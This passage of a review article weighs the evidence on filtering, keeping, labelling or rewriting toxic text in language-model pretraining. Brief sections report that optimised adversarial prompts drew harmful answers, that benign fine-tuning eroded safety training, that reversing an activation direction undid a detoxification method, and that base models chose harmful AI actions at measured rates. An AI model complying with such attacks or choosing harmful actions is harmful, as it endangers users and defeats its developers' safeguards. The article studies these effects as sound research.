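Longpre and colleagues also removed one source at a time from the Pile, and the results show that the kind of text removed matters more than the amount. Removing code and mathematics cut the corpus by 19%, as much as the toxicity filter at 0.5, and toxicity identification rose by 0.2%, while the filter lowered it by 1.6%. Removing either books or OpenWebText cut the corpus by only 7%, but identification fell by 1.3% and 1.5% respectively, and toxic generation fell by 6.2% and 5.2%. Removing Wikipedia, only 2% of the corpus, raised toxic generation by 4.2%.

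The differences in identification are again small. Without books, scores on the four tests fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points, less than the gap between the two sets of scores for the unfiltered C4 model. The changes in generation are not much more reliable, since removing the Pile's chat logs, subtitles and emails, about 1% of the text, moved one of the three generation measures by 3.5 points. Books and web pages are among the most varied parts of the Pile as well as the most toxic, so removing them can't show whether variety or toxicity matters.

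A better control, which Longpre and colleagues did not run, would be to remove the same amount of text at random and train several models on each version. If the models with random removals did as well as the unfiltered ones, the loss would come from what the toxicity filter removes. Ideally, the randomly removed documents would also match the toxic ones in length and source, because otherwise the effect of discarding a lot of fiction would look like the effect of discarding toxicity.

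*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) compared removing toxic sentences with removing the same number of non-toxic ones, using very small models trained on about 100 million words. Removing non-toxic sentences lowered scores on tests of grammar and general knowledge just as much as removing toxic ones, which supports the view that the general loss comes from having less text. Only the removal of toxic sentences produced the full drop in the models' preference for stereotypes. However, losing any sentence may affect a model trained on so little text more than it would a large one, and these tests did not measure how well the models identify toxic text.

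Another approach is to replace the toxic text. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, cut their corpus into 2,000-token pieces and swapped the 4% that scored 0.5 or more for toxicity on Perspective for the same number of non-toxic pieces. In their largest model, with 8.3 billion parameters, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 35% to 28%, and average accuracy on five general benchmarks hardly changed (64.9% to 64.8%). The score for detecting offensive and biased posts rose from 54.7 to 61.0. When they removed toxic documents from a smaller model's corpus without replacing them, that score fell by 8%.

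The detection scores are too weak to establish that performance drops because the model has less text overall rather than less toxic text, as those results seem to suggest. The models had only 32 examples in a prompt to learn the task from, and most scored close to 50, which is what guessing would produce. In the smaller models, replacing the removed text changed the score by between −1.1% and +5.5%. The 8% loss followed the removal of just 2.5% of documents, so chance is a likely explanation. The benchmark result is more informative because it suggests that a model can do without a small amount of toxic text if other text replaces it.

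*Dolma* (2024) also reports no general loss in performance from filtering. It compares two filters that remove single sentences instead of whole documents, using models of 1.2 billion parameters. The stricter filter removed 29% to 35% of the text and generally gave better benchmark results than the lenient one, which removed 5.5% to 7.3%. The final corpus still uses the lenient filter, because the stricter one would have left too little text to reach the target size. The result probably differs from Longpre and colleagues' partly because the test models trained on only 150 billion tokens from a far larger collection, so removing a third of that collection still left enough new text. The strict threshold was also low enough to catch barely toxic sentences, many of which may have been low-quality text.

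### Earlier evidence on prediction

The two earliest studies measured how well filtered models predict text, and they disagree somewhat about whether filtering also makes models worse at predicting harmless text. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, wrote racist and jingoistic sentences and used a language model to find documents that those sentences could plausibly follow. Models of 355 million parameters trained without these documents wrote less toxic text but did slightly worse on two prediction benchmarks than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. They still did better than a model trained on text filtered only with a blocklist, even though their corpus had gone through the same blocklist and was a further 3.7% smaller.

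Ngo and colleagues suspected that the models trained on filtered text scored lower because the benchmarks contain toxic text. They tested this with two 128-million-parameter models on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which models predict the last word of a passage from a novel. The model trained on unfiltered text got 49.0% right, and the one trained on blocklist-filtered text got 46.2%. Removing the test passages that contained blocklisted words left both scores almost unchanged, so the filtered model also did worse on passages without those words.

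In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, researchers at DeepMind trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4 with much stricter Perspective thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. With the filter at 0.1, the average prediction error rose only from 2.30 to 2.32 on harmless documents, but from 2.62 to 3.28 on toxic ones. This is good evidence that a filtered model mainly loses familiarity with toxic text. But the same model's score on LAMBADA also fell, from 50.1% to 43.9%, perhaps because novels contain a lot of text that Perspective flags.

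The DeepMind team also trained a simple toxicity classifier on the models' internal representations of text. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.78 to 0.73 when the model's training data was filtered at a threshold of 0.05. This agrees with the later identification results, but the filter removed more than three-quarters of the documents, so this comparison can't separate the effect of removing toxic text from the effect of having fewer documents either.

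### Text by and about marginalised groups

Some of the extra prediction error is on harmless text about particular groups. The DeepMind team measured it on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. The unfiltered model had nearly the same error on sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the error more for the women. The unfiltered model also predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about any other ethnic group, and filtering raised the error on these sentences the most.

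Filtering also raised the error more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English. This widened an existing gap, since the unfiltered model already had a higher error on the African American English tweets (5.53 against 4.77). The likely cause is that toxicity classifiers are biased against African American English, so filtering makes it rarer in the corpus.

### Do people agree that the filtered models are less toxic?

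Filtering reduced toxic output in the DeepMind experiments. After a harmless prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 44% without a toxicity filter to 28%, 20% and 17% at the three thresholds. After a toxic prompt, it fell from 87% to 63%, 56% and 41%. But the team used Perspective both to filter the corpus and to score the output, so the models might only have learned to avoid text that Perspective scores as toxic.

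At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per model to check the automatic scores from Perspective. Human toxicity ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the improvement was real. But the raters disagreed with Perspective much more about the filtered models. For the strongest detoxification methods, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Among the continuations scoring above 0.5 from the model filtered at 0.05, 30% contained the word "gay".

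As a model becomes less toxic, false alarms make up a growing share of what the classifier still flags. The drops in toxic generation that Longpre and colleagues measured with Perspective may therefore be smaller than the true drops. Automatic scoring can also create apparent differences between groups. By automatic scoring, a model trained on data filtered at a threshold of 0.05 was more likely to write something toxic after tweets in African American English than after White-aligned tweets (22% against 14%), but human raters found no clear difference.

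Developers can also reduce toxic output when the model generates text. The DeepMind team had a model trained on the unfiltered corpus write up to four continuations, and kept the one that a separate classifier found least toxic. This cut the chance of a toxic continuation after a harmless prompt from 44% to 5%, compared with 17% for the strictest corpus filter. Longpre and colleagues draw on results like this when they advise developers to preserve a model's ability to identify toxic text during pretraining and reduce toxic generation afterwards. For models that need to detect toxic text, they recommend an inverse filter.

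### Larger models

That advice is based on experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full set with larger ones. Prabhumoye and colleagues came closest with an 8.3-billion-parameter model, but they did not fine-tune it before testing how well it identified toxic text, so its scores can't confirm or refute the trade-off.

The best recent evidence on how the effects of filtering vary with model size comes from medical text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further its medical knowledge fell behind that of an unfiltered model of the same size. The filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, though less well than unfiltered models, and this gap was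 smaller for larger models. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered models did. If filtering toxic text had the same effects, larger models would lose less of their ability to identify toxicity. But the result may not apply to toxicity, because a model can recognise medical text largely from its vocabulary, whereas identifying hate speech often requires telling apart two sentences that contain the same slur.

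## Should models be trained on toxic text so that they can recognise and avoid it?

Filtering toxic text out of the pretraining corpus makes a base model much less likely to write such text and slightly worse at recognising it. But most people only use models that have also been post-trained, so in practice it matters more which corpus leads to the least toxic model after post-training. Some researchers want toxic text removed before pretraining because they believe post-training hides what a model has learned without erasing it. Others would keep the text, or even add more, because they believe a model can't detect or suppress something it doesn't represent clearly.

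### The case for removing it

In 2020 Gehman and colleagues continued training a model on selected text. The model then produced toxic text less often when unprompted, but could still produce it in response to a prompt. They asked whether a model can ever fully forget toxic text, and suggested that the model might have memorised toxic passages or that such passages are harder to unlearn than others.

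In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave a conventionally pretrained model safety training, after which it complied with 1.6% of harmful requests. After they fine-tuned it on school maths problems, it complied with 38.8%. The maths problems contained nothing harmful, so the safety training must have left the model's ability to comply largely intact.

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, looked for similar evidence inside a model. A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can read off which words are most probable at each layer. Using prompts that led a base model to a toxic word, they compared that model with a version trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of post-training that uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. In both versions, toxic words gained probability from about the tenth layer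 onwards, and the two differed only in the last three layers. But DPO had hardly worked, lowering the final probability of toxic words from 0.16 to 0.13, so this is weak evidence about models whose post-training succeeds.

### The case for keeping it, and Meta's choice

Meta did no additional filtering of the data used to train its Llama 2 language models. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) say this makes the models more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and avoids accidentally erasing demographic groups from the data. They also report observing that models trained this way need fewer examples to learn safe behaviour, but give no figures with the claim.

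On the ToxiGen benchmark, the largest Llama 2 base model wrote toxic text 24.6% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the largest Llama 1 model, although the smallest Llama 2 model improved on its predecessor. Touvron and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 did no better than rival models because its training data was not aggressively filtered, and they advise developers not to deploy the base models without safety training.

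The corpus may not have contained much toxic text anyway. A classifier gave only 0.2% of documents a score of 0.5 or more. However, the researchers averaged the scores of all the lines in a document, so one abusive paragraph in a long page would barely raise its score. Rathi and Radford say that most leading developers now do some basic filtering, and cite Meta's report on the later Llama 3 as an example.

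### Adding 4chan to the training data

The most direct test of the case for exposure is *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard. Their argument starts from how a model represents concepts. Its internal state is a long list of numbers, called activations, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. A model has to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The entanglement of a concept is its largest overlap with any other:

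entanglement of concept i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. If the direction for toxicity overlapped with the one for informal speech, for example, pushing a model away from toxicity would also make its writing stiffer.

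Li and colleagues suspected that concepts are more entangled when they are rare in the training data. They tested this with a tiny model that had to represent 12 artificial patterns in four dimensions. Three random processes generated the patterns, and one supplied less data than the other two. As its share of the data increased, the entanglement of its patterns fell sharply towards the average for the other patterns, about 0.8. Even the best possible arrangement would leave some patterns with an entanglement of at least 0.43. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but gives no reason to expect a benefit from making a concept more common than the others.

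The researchers then trained models with one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. They kept the amount of C4 constant and varied the proportion of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models at each level. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognising toxic text in ToxiGen. General knowledge hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%, accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan, 32.8% at the 20% level and 31.4% at the 25% level.

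Li and colleagues looked for a clearer internal representation of toxicity by training a simple classifier on the activations of each attention head, a component that combines information from different words. Average accuracy was only about 0.7 to 1.2 points higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained with none. However, the 4chan model had more heads whose classifiers were especially accurate, and steering uses those heads.

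Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text. A developer finds the direction that separates toxic from harmless text in certain attention heads, then shifts the activations towards the harmless side at every word. Li and colleagues steered the 30 heads that separated the two most accurately, at three strengths. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, fine-tuning on instructions, and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

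The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained with 10% 4chan, which responded best to steering. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so it shows how much each method damages the model. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
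|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

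The 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the C4 model before post-training, but less toxic after every method in the table. Steering worked less well when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, though still better than on the C4 model.

### Weaknesses of the 4chan result

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength is not quite fair, because medium and strong steering damage the 4chan model more. Medium steering raises its loss to 2.85, about the same as the C4 model's loss under strong steering (2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but not on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). This may be because ToxiGen focuses on hostility towards minority groups, which is common on that 4chan board, while RealToxicityPrompts uses openings from a wider range of web pages. With weak steering, which does little damage to either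 model, the 4chan model is less toxic on both.

The DPO results are more convincing, because the losses are almost equal and the 4chan model did much better on both tests. But DPO barely changed the C4 model, so it was a weak form of detoxification. Post-training with more safety examples might bring both models down to a similar level of toxicity. The gains from ordinary fine-tuning were only about two points.

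Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts optimised to draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the C4 model. With 200 prompts, that gap could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also can't show what happens to a model that has seen no toxic text. Li and colleagues treat C4 as almost completely clean, but about 2% of its pages are toxic by the Microsoft rubric, so their baseline model may have read hundreds of millions of tokens of toxic text. 4chan posts are also informal conversation, which C4 may lack. Training a control model with the same amount of text from a friendly forum would show whether the toxicity itself made the difference.

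Finally, Perspective scored all the output. In the earlier DeepMind experiments, human raters disagreed with Perspective most about the output of heavily detoxified models. Strong steering may lower the score partly by making the text less coherent, and it increased the 4chan model's perplexity by more than 80%.

### Training on safe pages only

Maini and colleagues tested the effect of removing nearly all unsafe text from the training data. They rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of these pages. They then gave each model the same kind of safety training, fine-tuned it on maths problems, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

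The model trained on the raw data complied with 38.8% of requests, and the one trained only on pages rated 0 complied with 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of the pages rated 1 to 3 lowered the rate to 33.6%. In one rewrite, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests based on the worst pages lowered the rate further, to 25.1%.

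The last addition was texts explaining why such requests are wrong. The paper gives the resulting rate as 23.0% in a chart and 20.0% in the text. The chart is probably right, since 23.0% also appears in the main results. The paper calls this step the largest gain, but by either figure refusals helped more. The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings gives only the overall fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, which also depends on labels and a special way of generating text.

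Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. But the rise of five points is modest, and keeping only the safest pages also removes harmless writing about sensitive subjects. The test measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, not whether it recognises them as harmful. A model may comply with a request for malware even if it recognises the harm, and one that refuses may still be poor at detecting hate speech.

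The later steps weaken the argument for training on toxic text itself. Compliance fell below the raw-data rate after the researchers added rewritten pages and left the originals out. A model may therefore need text that discusses abuse, but not the abusive text itself. If so, the pages that the Microsoft rubric calls "topical" would be more valuable than the toxic ones.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with text about AI systems. Filtering it out reduced the rate at which a base model chose harmful actions from 45% to 31%, but adding examples of well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%. Adding examples of badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51%, yet after post-training that model did better than the one trained without them. The researchers think this may be the same effect that Li and colleagues found.

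### Labelling, rewriting and suppressing

Researchers have tried several ways to let a model learn from toxic text without learning to write it. The simplest is to label the text. Prabhumoye and colleagues put a toxicity score or a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before each training text, then used the non-toxic label as a prompt when generating text. The model learns to predict both toxic and non-toxic text, but associates each with its label. Maini and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Korbak and colleagues (2023), models of around 100 million parameters were less toxic after training on text labelled with preference scores than after ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

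When Li and colleagues tested the two kinds of label from Prabhumoye and colleagues, toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 41.4 to 22.0 with score labels and 19.0 with sentence labels. On RealToxicityPrompts it fell only slightly, from 31.2 to 28.3 with scores and 30.1 with sentences. If they applied the labels to C4, the model would have had few toxic examples to learn from, which would put labelling at a disadvantage.

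Maini and colleagues instead inserted a special warning marker at 5% of positions throughout unsafe passages. As the model writes, their method considers several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker. This reduced compliance after the maths fine-tuning from 23.0% to 8.3%. Adding the marker only during post-training gave about 30%. However, the 8.3% model also appears to have been trained on the rewritten pages and refusals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from using the marker early.

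Some researchers rewrite toxic text before training a model on it. Maini and colleagues' rewrites add an explanation of the harm, whereas Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, try to keep the meaning and remove only the toxic wording. They use one language model to rewrite the text and a second, trained on hate speech, to identify words to avoid. When the second model gives a word a much higher probability than the first does, the method makes that word less likely to be chosen. It then produces several versions and picks one that scores low on toxicity and high on similarity to the original.

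Shao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL, an older model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on a rewritten hate speech dataset. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 54% to 18% for the kinds of hate in the dataset, and from 40% to 19% for hostility towards disabled people, which the dataset did not cover. The output became less fluent and much more repetitive, with the share of distinct three-word sequences falling from 0.46 to 0.22. Accuracy on MMLU fell by one point. GPT2-XL had already been pretrained on ordinary web text, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained only on rewritten text would behave. The rewriting also kept the original meaning, which is risky because a racist claim is still racist in polite language.

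IF-Guide, the method from Coalson and colleagues, leaves the toxic text in place but trains the model not to predict it. It first estimates how much each training token increases the probability of toxic output, and subtracts the token's effect on harmless output so as not to penalise common words. It then selects up to 2% of tokens, including the immediate neighbours of the most harmful ones. Normal training minimises a loss that falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct next token. IF-Guide reverses this for the selected tokens:

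loss = −Σ log P(other tokens) + Σ log P(selected tokens).

The model still receives the selected tokens as context for what follows. In a one-billion-parameter model, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 59% to 6.5%, compared with 36% for a toxicity filter that replaced toxic documents with clean text. The method also reduced accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage, a measure of general ability, from 50.9% to 46.4%, while the filter reduced it to 49.1%. Coalson and colleagues trained on only one billion tokens and expect the loss in ability to be smaller with more data.

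IF-Guide reports that its models have no internal direction for toxicity, but one of its experiments suggests otherwise. In that experiment, one direction appeared to suppress toxic output, and pushing the activations the opposite way led to at least one toxic continuation for every prompt. This fits the view that a model needs some representation of toxicity to avoid it. It also means that someone with access to the model's internals could undo the protection. Applying IF-Guide after pretraining still reduced toxicity substantially, with almost no loss of fluency, so late intervention can work whether or not it removes what the model has learned.

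### Removing a subject is different from removing a way of speaking

Rathi and Radford found that token-level filtering of medical text made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. They suggest that the model was mainly distinguishing familiar words from unfamiliar ones, and their filtered models did struggle to tell neurology from infectious disease, two subjects that the filter had removed. Toxic sentences are mostly made of familiar words, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to recognise and avoid toxic text without training on it.

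Developers who remove text about dangerous viruses want the model to lack that knowledge, but those who remove racist abuse usually still want the model to recognise abuse, for example when moderating comments or helping someone who has received a threat. Filtering is also less likely to prevent a model from producing abuse than from describing a laboratory procedure, because a model can put together an insult from ordinary words but can't easily work out a procedure it has never read about.
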